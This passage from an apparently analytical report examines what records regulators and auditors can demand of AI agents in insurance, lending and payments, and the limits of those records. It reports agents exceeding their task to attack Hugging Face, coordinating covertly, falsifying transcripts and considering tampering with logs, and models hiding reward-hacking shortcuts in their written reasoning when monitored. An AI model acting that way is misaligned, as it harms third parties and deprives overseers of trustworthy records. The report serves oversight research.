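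The denial letter would be correct about the criterion and Monday's note. The hospital could spot the mistake by comparing the letter with its own copy of Tuesday's note. The patient might not know Tuesday's note exists, so the letter should list the documents used in the decision and their dates.

An examiner could find the broader problem without waiting for her to appeal. The document system's log would show that the doctor's account opened nothing between Tuesday's note and Wednesday's signature. The examiner could run the same check on every denial the insurer issued that year and list those in which no clinician had opened the file.

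A gate could have held back the letter. Before releasing any denial based on medical necessity, the gate should use records in systems outside the agent's control to check that a licensed clinician opened the newest medical evidence and then signed that particular decision. If another note arrives before the letter goes out, the gate should return the claim to the clinician.

Federal rules also bar the original decision-maker and that person's subordinates from deciding the appeal, and the new reviewer must not defer to the first decision. If the agent that recommended the denial also summarises the file for the new reviewer, it could leave out Tuesday's note again. The reviewer should therefore start from the original documents, and the appeal record should list which ones they opened. That list can show that the reviewer opened the note, but not that they read it, and the reason written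 in the file may not be the real reason for the decision.

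## What can regulators already demand to see?

Claims examiners and trial inspectors work from rules written for one industry, but regulators can also ask for records of an agent's work under wider laws on AI, financial conduct and credit. Most of these laws require a company to keep records and hold it responsible for what the agent does. None of the main rules in the EU, the UK, the US or Singapore lets an agent do more because it has a good record, although the EU's AI Act will require companies to suspend some systems when the evidence becomes unfavorable.

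### Logs and oversight in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to *high-risk* systems. These are mainly systems for the uses listed in its Annex III, such as credit scoring, and products covered by the safety laws in its Annex I, such as medical devices. Some duties fall on the *provider*, which develops the system, and others on the deployer.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its life. The logs must help the provider and the deployer spot risks and monitor the system. The article lists what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, where they must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. For other systems, the provider has to decide which events matter. Zhao points out that Article 12 does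 not specify which records would settle a given claim about an agent. An insurer's agent that logged every payout but never who approved it might still comply, even though nobody could check whether the payouts followed the insurer's own approval rule.

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limitations, stop it, and stay alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* explains that the required oversight grows with the system's autonomy. But under Article 14, even ten thousand correct decisions do not by themselves entitle a deployer to watch an agent less closely.

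Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions must keep them with the documents that financial law already requires, according to the text of Article 26(6) in Cyberday's *Minimum log retention periods in deployed high-risk AI systems*. If another company runs one of the agent's tools and controls that tool's log, the two articles might not cover that log, and a deployer would need a contract with the company to get it.

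Six months can be too short a time to keep logs. The outside reviewer who overturned Cigna's vitamin D denial ruled seven months after the test. A company that deleted its logs at the six-month minimum might have had none left to show a reviewer. The requirement that the retention period suit the system's purpose should push companies to keep logs longer, but the companies themselves first judge how long is suitable.

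Under Article 21, a provider must give authorities access to the logs if they make a reasoned request. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must also cooperate with authorities and tell them about risks and incidents.

Article 26(5) comes closest to a rule that ties permission to evidence. A deployer must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think that normal use endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend that use and notify the provider and the authorities. Evidence of such a danger can therefore stop an agent, but no matching clause expands what an agent may do when the evidence is good.

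These duties do not apply yet. Those for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

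Until then, European regulators have to use older laws. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It has exceptions, such as explicit consent, and people can usually ask for a human to intervene. The restriction depends on the kind of decision, regardless of the software's track record.

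### Which payments, enrolments and claims are high-risk?

On 19 May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to a newsletter by Lehtmets. Annex III has eight areas, including education, employment and access to essential services, and none of them covers making payments. Point 5 is the closest to the three kinds of work discussed here, and the European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples for it. The table applies the annex and those examples to particular tasks.

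| What the agent does | Closest line in Annex III | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Pays a supplier or buys goods | None | No |
| Screens payments for fraud | 5(b), which exempts detecting financial fraud | No |
| Assesses whether a person can repay a loan | 5(b), creditworthiness | Yes |
| Decides whether a person qualifies for public healthcare | 5(a), public benefits and services | Yes |
| Checks a patient against a drug company's trial criteria | 5(a), if any | Probably not |
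| Assesses a person's risk or sets the price for health insurance | 5(c), life and health insurance | Yes |
| Submits a form for a private health plan | 5(c), but only if the agent also assesses risk or price | No |
| Approves or denies a private health insurance claim | 5(c), which leaves out claims management | No |
| Approves or denies a person's claim for a public health benefit | 5(a) | Yes |
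| Settles a claim for a damaged car or a burst pipe | None | No |

Clinical trials are the hardest to classify. Point 5(a) covers essential public services, including healthcare, provided by an authority or on its behalf. A drug company's trial offers an experimental treatment to a limited number of volunteers, so it probably falls outside this point. The answer is less clear if a public hospital's agent controls who can get a treatment available only through a trial. Screening software might also qualify as a medical device, which could make it high-risk under Annex I and subject to the 2028 date.

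The results for insurance are odd. A system that flags a claim for public sickness benefit is high-risk even if an employee then takes over, because the flag could delay the payment. But point 5(c) does not cover a private insurer's agent that denies a month of rehabilitation. The Commission reasons that handling a claim means checking it against the policy and working out the amount, which differs from assessing a customer's risk or setting a price. That distinction fits the wording of the annex, but it excludes the kind of decision at issue in the lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth.

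Some systems fall within the annex but are exempt from the duties because their role is minor. One of the Commission's examples is software that summarises medical reports for an employee who decides on a public health benefit. The exemption applies only if that employee has to review the relevant information before deciding. The document system's log could show whether employees open the reports before approving the summaries. If they don't, the software has in effect taken on a larger role.

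Combining tasks in one system can also change what must be logged. William Fry's *High-risk AI in financial services* explains that, under the draft guidelines, a system with a broad purpose is high-risk as a whole if one of its intended functions is high-risk. An insurer that used one agent to price health cover and pay claims would therefore have to log both tasks. It could avoid having to log the claims work by using a separate system for each task, but the two systems together might be harder to audit.

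### What the UK's financial regulator expects

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, applies its general rules to AI. The most important is the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and help them pursue their financial goals.

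The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November 2026, sets out how this applies to agents. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the regulator expects firms to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks this creates and which controls they need, both in real time and under stress. To show this, a firm would need not only a log of payments but also a record of the agent's limits, who set them, and what happened when someone tested the controls.

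Firms also have to prepare for agents that customers bring. A bank should work out how to tell that it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. Visa's signed requests could help a bank recognise an agent. A payment mandate could help it establish the customer's consent and the agent's permissions, but only if the customer's agent carries one. The FCA leaves firms to find their own method. It also asks them to consider whether to accept an agent's payment instructions at all, given the liability they might take on.

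The FCA's separate advice to consumers describes several ways to delegate to an agent, including approving each transaction and letting the agent act within limits set in advance, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). If the customer approves each transaction, the bank needs a record that the customer approved that particular payment. If the customer sets limits, the bank needs a record of those limits, the date the customer set them and a running total of what the agent has spent.

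A month earlier, the regulator had published examples of good and poor practice in the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), drawn from its supervision of firms, its contacts with industry and its AI testing programmes. It has since updated them, most recently on 1 December. Firms had welcomed the FCA's promise not to write special rules for AI but found it hard to tell how the general ones applied, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), an article from the law firm Latham & Watkins. A parliamentary committee had also called for practical guidance by the end of the year. The examples cover three areas:

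- the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers
- governance and accountability
- operational resilience, meaning a firm's ability to keep working through faults and attacks.

O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reports the regulator's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and be ready to prove that they meet the FCA's expectations. The examples are guidance, so a firm that works differently has not automatically broken a rule, but supervisors can use them to assess it. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect action over failings the FCA has detected at more than 200 companies.

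### Why senior managers have a personal reason to want records

A firm and its senior managers are responsible for an AI agent whether the firm built it or bought it. In December 2025, the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, said the regulator would use its senior managers regime to hold bosses responsible for agents' wrongdoing, according to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). Under that regime, each senior manager has a written statement of the parts of the business they are responsible for. When the firm breaks a rule in one of those parts, the FCA can penalise the manager if it shows that they did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

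Suppose a bank's head of payments raises an agent's limit from £1,000 to £10,000, and the agent then pays several forged invoices. The FCA would want to know who proposed the change, what evidence the head of payments had seen and what the bank did after the first complaint. Even a complete log of the agent's actions could contain none of this, because people made these decisions. The bank would need minutes, test results and a dated approval.

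Records can also count against a manager. A manager who left many alerts about an agent unread, like the emails that Knight Capital's staff ignored, would struggle to argue that they had taken reasonable steps.

The regime therefore connects autonomy to records indirectly. A manager who cannot find out what an agent has been doing has a good reason not to give it more freedom. That reason is stronger when the manager thinks an investigation is likely, and different managers could accept very different evidence for the same agent.

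### Why US lenders must give specific reasons

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses someone credit to give the main reasons. These must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It is not enough to say that the applicant failed the lender's internal standards or scored too low. Specific reasons help people correct mistakes in their files and make it harder for lenders to hide discrimination. For consumer loans, the lender generally has to keep the application and the information it used for 25 months after notifying the applicant, more than four times the AI Act's minimum.

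The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned lenders in 2023 that using AI did not excuse them from giving accurate reasons. It withdrew the warning in May 2025, but according to *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, the duty to give accurate reasons is in Regulation B, and this year's amendments left it unchanged.

An agent can make it hard to give accurate reasons for a decision. In the systems the paper describes, one agent retrieves documents, another reasons about them and a third combines the results into a decision. Suppose an applicant earns $48,000. The lender's current policy requires $45,000, but the first agent retrieves last year's policy, which required $50,000, and the system refuses the loan. A letter giving "insufficient income" as the reason would describe the factor the system used, but the refusal would still be a mistake. To find the mistake, the lender would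 need a record of which policy the first agent passed on. The paper therefore recommends recording the messages between agents, because logs of each model's calls would not connect the document to the outcome.

Something similar happened in the identity-checking system behind the paper. An outdated policy in the document store led the agents to ask customers for extra checks they no longer needed. Logs of the agents' tool calls existed too, but nobody could match them to individual customers' cases. Internal auditors found both problems, which simulated attacks had not revealed.

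This deployment is also the basis for the paper's finding that no agent framework produced adequate records of individual decisions without extra components. Consultants wrote the paper about their own work, so the finding is weak evidence about other companies' systems, and framework developers may have added features since. The underlying difficulty is more likely to apply elsewhere, because a framework's designers know which tools an agent called, but only the lender knows which facts the law requires it to disclose.

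Of these rules, Regulation B comes closest to making an individual action depend on its record. A lender that cannot reconstruct the reasons for refusing a loan cannot lawfully state them to the applicant, so it should not let an agent refuse the loan. The agent's performance on earlier applications is irrelevant under the rule.

### Bank guidance that leaves agents out

For most of the past 15 years, US bank examiners had detailed guidance on *model risk*, the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The main document, SR 11-7 (2011), called for independent checks of models and good documentation. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2.

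SR 26-2 does not cover generative or agentic AI. The regulators described such models as "novel and rapidly evolving" and left them to banks' general risk management, according to *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*. So if an agent looks up a conventional credit score and acts on it, the guidance covers the score but not the agent.

Examiners can still ask a bank about its agents, because they supervise everything a bank does. But they have no shared list of what an agent's documentation should contain, so two examiners could reasonably ask similar banks for quite different evidence.

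### Singapore's voluntary approach

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for AI agents. It advises companies to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before launch, decide which actions need a person's approval, test and monitor the agent, and tell users what it can do. It also recommends a gradual rollout, which resembles widening an agent's limits as its history grows, but it does not specify how good that history has to be.

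The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 that cover AI agents. Under the proposal, a bank or insurer would list its uses of AI and rate each one by its possible impact, complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. Uses with higher ratings would need stronger controls. An inspector could ask for the list and the reasons for each rating. As in the EU, greater reliance on an agent would require stronger controls, and a clean record would not automatically loosen them.

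Singapore also hosted the meeting behind the 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), which sets priorities for AI safety research. A companion report on agents has ten principles, including traceable identity, auditability, human oversight and *least privilege*, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs. More than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of leading AI companies and government institutes, contributed to the main report, which suggests wide agreement that agents should be auditable. The consensus gives regulators no new powers, since Bengio and colleagues describe it as scientific and "not a policy document". They also note that some of the ten principles are much easier to put into practice than others, and that systems of several agents are among the least settled areas.

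### Do agents need rules of their own?

The FCA thinks its existing rules are enough for now. In June 2026 it repeated that it does not plan rules specific to AI, according to Buzzacott's *AI in asset management*. The industry body UK Finance (2025) wants more clarity but warns against introducing regulation or guidance "prematurely".

*The Mills Review*, an FCA study of AI in consumer finance led by Sheldon Mills and published in July 2026, makes the fullest case for this position. Mills accepts that risks change once software acts instead of recommending. But he counts more than 20 advanced models released since he began work in late 2025, and argues that nobody should "rush to write rules". He prefers to judge firms by results for customers, as the Consumer Duty does. The draft standards for agents' logs give his caution some support. Sharif took five months to close the loophole for logs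 written after the event, and a regulator could have taken much longer to amend a law with the same flaw.

The Mills Review expects agents to gain autonomy. It describes five roles for people, starting with operator, collaborator and consultant, according to TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*. Feng and colleagues use the same names for their first three levels of autonomy. Freshfields reports that research for the review found one in five UK adults are open to letting AI make decisions for them. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard quotes the review's conditions for making more automated services workable, which include auditable systems that can pass difficult cases to people. These conditions are close to the idea of conditional autonomy, but they are a judgement about what would work and do not bind any firm.

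The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the opposing view from a speech given before the review: "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". The speaker doubted that a person could realistically check everything an agent does and suggested that firms may need more sophisticated governance.

Existing duties deal well with the question of who is responsible, so no new law is needed to establish that a bank answers for its own agent. Several UK regulators say in a joint paper that they will not accept "my agent did it" as a defence, according to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*.

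Regulators' existing powers work less well when the company behind the agent is not a regulated firm. The Consumer Duty binds firms that the FCA has authorised, but a technology company without that authorisation might offer an agent that gradually moves from explaining loans to arranging them. The FCA warns such companies that this change could require authorisation, and that calling themselves technology providers will not exempt them. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the FCA was to review within three to six months where the boundary for authorisation lies.

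No single firm can solve the problem of reading other companies' records. A bank can check a customer's consent only if the customer's agent supplies it in a form the bank can verify. Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes outcome of Mills Review on AI-driven change* (2026) reports that the review recommended that the FCA work on permissions, authentication and consumer control. The FCA also plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with technology companies and financial firms, where they could agree on a format.

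Regulators can judge firms by results only if they can see the results. Wrongly denied insurance claims often stay hidden because few people appeal, and a customer may never notice that an agent chose a worse loan.

A narrow rule about records would deal with much of this without fixing how much autonomy agents may have. It could require firms to keep evidence of each agent's authority and actions, including at least one record that the agent does not write, and to check a random sample of unchallenged decisions. Firms could choose their own technology but would bear the cost, which could be hard to justify for an agent that only answers questions about opening hours. The rule should therefore apply only to agents that can move money or decide what someone is entitled to.

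### What an inspector would ask for

Zhao distinguishes between the agent's configuration before it runs, the steps recorded while it runs and the finished record afterwards. An inspector should ask for all three. One who asks only for "the agent's logs" will probably receive a large file that the agent's own software wrote.

IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often present an organisation chart as evidence of human oversight, but a chart does not show that anyone oversaw anything. Better evidence would name the reviewer and show what that person could decide, what triggered their involvement, who they could pass a problem to, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

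A regulator inspecting a payment agent could start with the bank's ledger for one week and match each debit to a grant and to the agent's log. It could then look at the payments that failed to match, the actions the gate blocked, and any changes to the agent's limits shortly before or after them. This is much easier if one case number links all the records. The same method works for enrolments and claims, with the hospital's or insurer's document system in place of the ledger.

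| Subject | What the inspector wants to know | Records to request | Who or what writes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | What was the agent able to do on that date? | Model and software versions, tools, spending limits, approval settings, rules in force | The deployer's release system; the vendor, for the model version |
| Authority | Who allowed this action, and who answers for the agent? | The grant or mandate with its exact details; the manager's approval of the agent's limits | The authorisation server or the user's device; the manager who approved the limits |
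| Actions | What did the agent do, and did it take effect? | Intent and outcome records, matched to an independent record | The gate; the bank, laboratory, mail gateway or document system |
| Exceptions | When did the normal process fail, and who dealt with it? | Blocked actions, overrides, actions allowed during an outage, cases that remain undecidable | The gate; the reviewer, in a system the agent cannot edit |
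| Changes | What was different before and after a problem? | New models, tools, rules and limits, with test results and approvals | The deployer's change-control system; the testers and the person who approved the change |
| Incidents | What went wrong, and how quickly did the company respond? | Alerts, complaints, suspensions, refunds or corrected decisions, reports to authorities | The monitoring system; the complaints team; the authority that received the report |

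## What can a complete record not show or prevent?

If these records are complete and authentic, an inspector can establish what the agent did, who authorised it and which checkable rules it broke. But the records may not explain why the agent acted as it did, and no field in them can settle whether it treated a customer fairly. They also cannot undo the result, and they do not expose the agent itself to penalties, because it has no money or licence to lose.

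### Why an agent's written reasoning may not explain its action

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. Logging it looks like an easy way to record an agent's reasons. If an insurer's agent writes that it recommended a denial because the patient managed only one hour of therapy a day, an examiner might accept that explanation.

But the model generates this text just as it generates the recommendation, so the text is not a direct record of the computation behind the decision. It may omit something that influenced the decision or include a reason that made no difference. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it states what actually produced the answer.

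In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested faithfulness by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are far behind today's best, so the percentages are out of date, but the same problem could still occur. An agent reviewing a claim file could be influenced by a note calling the patient a frequent complainer, yet write only about the therapy.

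Training can make a model's reasoning less faithful. Developers reward a model for good results, and it sometimes learns shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes Google's approach to safety for a new model. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of forum posts, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

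The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving greatly, although its conduct was probably getting worse.

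In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the drop. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the percentages may differ for commercial agents.

There is still a good case for logging the reasoning. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025), researchers used a second language model to check a coding agent's reasoning for shortcuts. This could be far more effective than monitoring the agent's actions and outputs alone, even when the second model was the weaker of the two. They then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. A little of this pressure improved the agent's behaviour, but too much taught it to hide its intentions while still taking shortcuts.

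Written reasoning can therefore give an auditor useful leads, but it is weak proof. Even at the end of Google's run, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. If a payment agent writes that it will skip a sanctions check to save time, an auditor should find out whether the check was run. The auditor still needs the record of the check itself when the agent mentions no such plan.

Deployers should also be wary of making an agent's permissions depend on how its reasoning reads. If a developer later trained the agent to keep its permissions, the training could have the same effect as Google's penalty. Even without training, a company that chose the model with the cleanest-looking reasoning might get the one that omits the most.

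Changing one fact and rerunning the case is a more reliable way to find out what influences an agent. The insurer could take 200 closed claims that contain a note about complaints, delete the note and rerun them in a test system. It should also rerun the unedited files, because models can give different answers to the same question. If 30 recommendations change without the note and only four change in the unedited files, the note probably matters, whatever reasons the agent gave. This test requires the original documents and the same version of the model. It can reveal a tendency across many claims, but not why the agent recommended a particular denial.

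Some laws require the actual reasons for a decision, as US law does for lenders. In these cases, it is safer to let fixed rules decide and use the language model only to extract facts, as Kern's screening system does. The reasons are then the rules that applied, although the model could still have extracted a fact incorrectly.

### What investigators learned from the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor to OpenAI for six days to find out what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail what good records can achieve after harm has occurred.

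The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on an unauthorised message board. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They reconstructed the order of events and identified the agents that had coordinated the work. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scoring them, rather than to steal the answers. Agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but they joined it anyway.

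Better transcripts might have made the investigators' work easier, but they would not have protected Hugging Face. The attack began on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. The investigators first arrived at OpenAI on 29 July and published their report on 26 August.

Other safeguards might have prevented the agents' actions. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests to measure the agents' full ability. METR did not assess those filters but thinks they would probably have blocked many of the actions. Effective isolation would have kept the agents from working together. In a bank or hospital, the equivalents are a check that can block each consequential action before it happens and credentials that give the agent access only to what its task needs.

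The amount of material was also a problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. This used about $400,000 of computing credits and produced over a thousand pages of analysis. The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. METR also could not rule out that the agents had lied.

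A hospital that keeps full transcripts of its agents' conversations and reasoning could easily collect more than its staff can read. A payment log is much simpler, and ordinary software can search it for most violations.

METR's records were also incomplete. They contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board, and agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. An independent record could have exposed such falsifications, but investigators would still have read it only after the attack.

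### How long a mistake stays correctable

Records can limit harm if someone reads them while the mistake can still be corrected. Nian and colleagues call the delay between a violation and its discovery *audit detection latency*. They use it to describe the quality of an audit and do not make it a condition of auditability, so a system could meet their definition of auditable even if auditors discovered every violation a year after it happened.

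Suppose a shop's agent issues 200 refunds a day and a faulty setting makes each one $50 too large. If staff review the log once a week, they may find the error only after 1,400 refunds and $70,000 in overpayments. A daily review would limit the loss to about $10,000. Either way, the log lists every customer's name and the exact amount overpaid, so the shop can ask for the money back, deduct it from future credits or write it off.

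Suppose a hospital's agent schedules follow-up treatment for stroke patients and wrongly leaves out ten patients a day. After a week, 70 patients have no appointment. With a log of the agent's decisions, the hospital could identify these patients and schedule those it can still treat in time, but the log would not help a patient who had a second stroke on the third day. A daily review would reduce the number of patients at risk but might still come too late for some.

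A gate can block a mistaken refund because the agent has to request it, but it can't catch an overlooked patient, because the agent requests nothing. The action log might not contain an entry either, since the agent took no action. The hospital therefore needs a separate list of everyone due for treatment, taken from its patient records, and an alarm for any patient without an appointment by a set date.

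A reversible mistake can also become irreversible with time. A shop can recover a refund more easily before the customer closes the account, and an insurer can easily reverse a denial on the day it issues it. For each kind of action, a deployer should estimate how long a mistake stays correctable and how long a review takes to find it. If the review would find the mistake too late, a person or an automated system has to check the action before the agent takes it.

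### Whom the record deters

Audits deter accountants from stealing because an accountant who is caught could lose savings, a job and a professional licence. An AI agent has none of these. A deployer can withdraw its permissions, but the risk of losing them affects what the agent does only if its training or instructions make it respond to that risk.

The Hugging Face case provides some evidence that expecting a check can lead agents to consider tampering with their records rather than deter them from cheating. OpenAI had not set up an automated scorer to read the agents' transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, but agents believed that it had. Many cheated anyway, and at least 20% of the agents METR studied showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tests, because the results would help other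 agents.

This is one incident, and it mostly involved a research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. Many of the agents also had tasks they couldn't complete as instructed. A commercial payment agent might behave much better, but a deployer can't assume that knowing about the log will make an agent follow the rules.

Records deter misconduct mainly by raising the chance that a regulator, court or customer will catch the people and companies responsible. Suppose an insurer could save $2 million a year by employing too few doctors to review its agent's denials. If the chance of discovery is 2% and the fine would be $20 million, the expected fine is $400,000, so understaffing looks profitable. If better records raise the chance to 20%, the expected fine rises to $4 million, which is more than the insurer would save.

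But if the maximum fine is $5 million, the expected fine is only $1 million even with the better records. Companies also care about their reputation and licences, so the real calculation is more complicated. Still, records deter little unless an authority reads them and can impose a large enough penalty.

### Does logging approvals shift the blame?

A serious objection is that logging lets companies blame junior employees. Suppose a claims supervisor has to approve 300 of an agent's payouts in a seven-hour shift, which leaves 84 seconds for each, including the time to open the file. The log shows her name next to every payout. When one turns out to be fraudulent, the company can point to her approval, even though it gave her too little time to check properly. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for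 a system they barely control.

An authorisation server's grant does not solve this because, as Zhao points out, neither a grant nor a logged confirmation shows what the person approving the action understood. A log of confirmations also does not show that she stayed alert to automation bias. Zhao adds that finding a policy breach does not by itself decide who is legally liable.

The objection is right about logs that contain only names and times. But keeping no log would not help the supervisor. Her employer could still say that approving payouts was her job, and she would have no evidence that it gave her 84 seconds for each one. The log should therefore include her workload, the material she saw, any targets, and what happened when she refused a payout. In the Cigna dispute, the doctors' monthly scorecards show more about their working conditions than their signatures do.

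A senior manager should also sign off on the workload, so that the record links an impossible job to the person who designed it. The supervisor needs a right to a copy of the log, because otherwise the company could use the parts that help its case and withhold the rest.

Companies can also test whether approval works. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays they check. An insurer could add ten faulty payouts to the supervisor's weekly queue and make sure none could reach the bank. If she caught only three, the insurer would know her approval was a poor safeguard and could reduce her workload before a real fraud got through.

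Zhao suggests having people approve a defined batch of actions through the authorisation server instead of confirming each action in the agent's interface. For supplier payments, a manager might approve 40 suppliers, each with a verified bank account and a monthly limit. Those 40 careful decisions could replace hundreds of hurried ones. Batch approval works less well for insurance claims, where the facts differ each time, so an insurer may have to employ more reviewers or give the agent less work.

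### Rules that no field can settle

Some rules are hard to check even with a complete record. A *semantic* rule, such as "Treat the customer fairly," depends on the meaning of what someone said or did, unlike a structural rule.

Suppose two customers each claim £1,000 for furniture damaged by a leak. An insurer's agent offers each £800. Both accept within ten minutes and receive the money the next day. The first customer had asked for a quick settlement. The second had told the agent that her husband had died that week and she could not face the paperwork, and the agent had replied that the offer would expire at midnight.

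The amounts, times and policy terms are the same for both claims. A full transcript shows the difference, but someone still has to decide whether the deadline put unfair pressure on the second customer. The insurer could add a field for "treated fairly", but whoever filled it in would have to make that judgement first.

Companies can turn parts of a semantic rule into structural ones.

| Rule | What a program can check | What needs judgement |
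|---|---|---|
| Treat the customer fairly | The customer had at least 14 days to accept, and the agent explained how to complain | Whether the agent took advantage of this customer's situation |
| Disclose nothing that could identify a customer | The email contains no name, address or account number | Whether the remaining details point to one person |
| Explain the trial in language the patient can understand | The patient received the approved form in their own language | Whether the explanation suited this patient |

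These checks would have caught the midnight deadline, but not an agent that gave the widow 14 days and then sent her a reminder every morning. A limit on reminders would fix that case, but there will always be others. A company that measures only the structural parts of the rule may also come to treat them as the whole rule.

METR's experience is a warning against relying on another language model to read every transcript and judge whether the agent was fair. METR's AI analysts often uncritically adopted the reviewed agent's point of view. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. The first AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

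An AI reviewer can still help choose which transcripts people should read first. People should also read a random sample of the others, because otherwise they would never see the kinds of unfairness the AI reviewer misses. If two people independently judge the same 100 transcripts and disagree on 12, the insurer can use those 12 to clarify its guidance. The reviewers should record their reasons and the version of the guidance they used, so that a regulator can examine their judgements as well as the agent's conduct.

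The insurer could also ask a sample of customers whether they understood the offer and felt free to refuse it, because complaints alone would miss many problems, just as appeals miss many wrong denials. If the insurer and a customer disagree about fairness, an ombudsman or a court should decide, because the insurer has a financial interest in the answer.

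## How much clean history justifies more autonomy, and who can check it?

Although the main AI rules do not reward an agent's good record, some older rules reward payment firms and doctors for theirs. When a customer pays online in the EU, the payment firm must normally confirm the customer's identity with two checks, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. Under *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, part of the EU's technical rules on payments, a firm may skip this step for low-risk payments while its fraud rate stays low. The firm calculates this rate by dividing the value of fraudulent remote payments over 90 days by the value of all remote payments of the same type, and auditors check the result. A firm with a lower rate may exempt larger payments.

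| Largest exempt payment | Highest fraud rate for cards | Highest fraud rate for bank transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A firm must tell its regulator as soon as its rate exceeds the limit. After two consecutive quarters over the limit, it loses the exemption for payments in that band, and it regains the exemption after one quarter within the limit. Even a firm with a low rate must check each payment for warning signs such as malware. The EU is replacing the directive behind these rules, and *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position on 29 October.

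A question published in *Calculation of fraud rates in relation to Exemption Threshold Values (ETVs)*, from the EU's banking authority (EBA), describes "significant confusion" over whether firms could calculate a separate fraud rate for each band. A rule for agents would also need to define its rate precisely, or deployers could choose the calculation that made their agents look best.

Texas has a similar rule for doctors. Under an act in force since September 2025, a health insurer may not require advance approval for a treatment if the doctor provided it at least five times in the past year and at least 90% of the doctor's requests met the insurer's criteria. The insurer can withdraw the exemption if a review of 5 to 20 randomly chosen claims finds that fewer than 90% met those criteria, and the doctor can appeal to an independent reviewer. The medical news site MDedge reported that only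 3% of providers qualified under an earlier version of the law.

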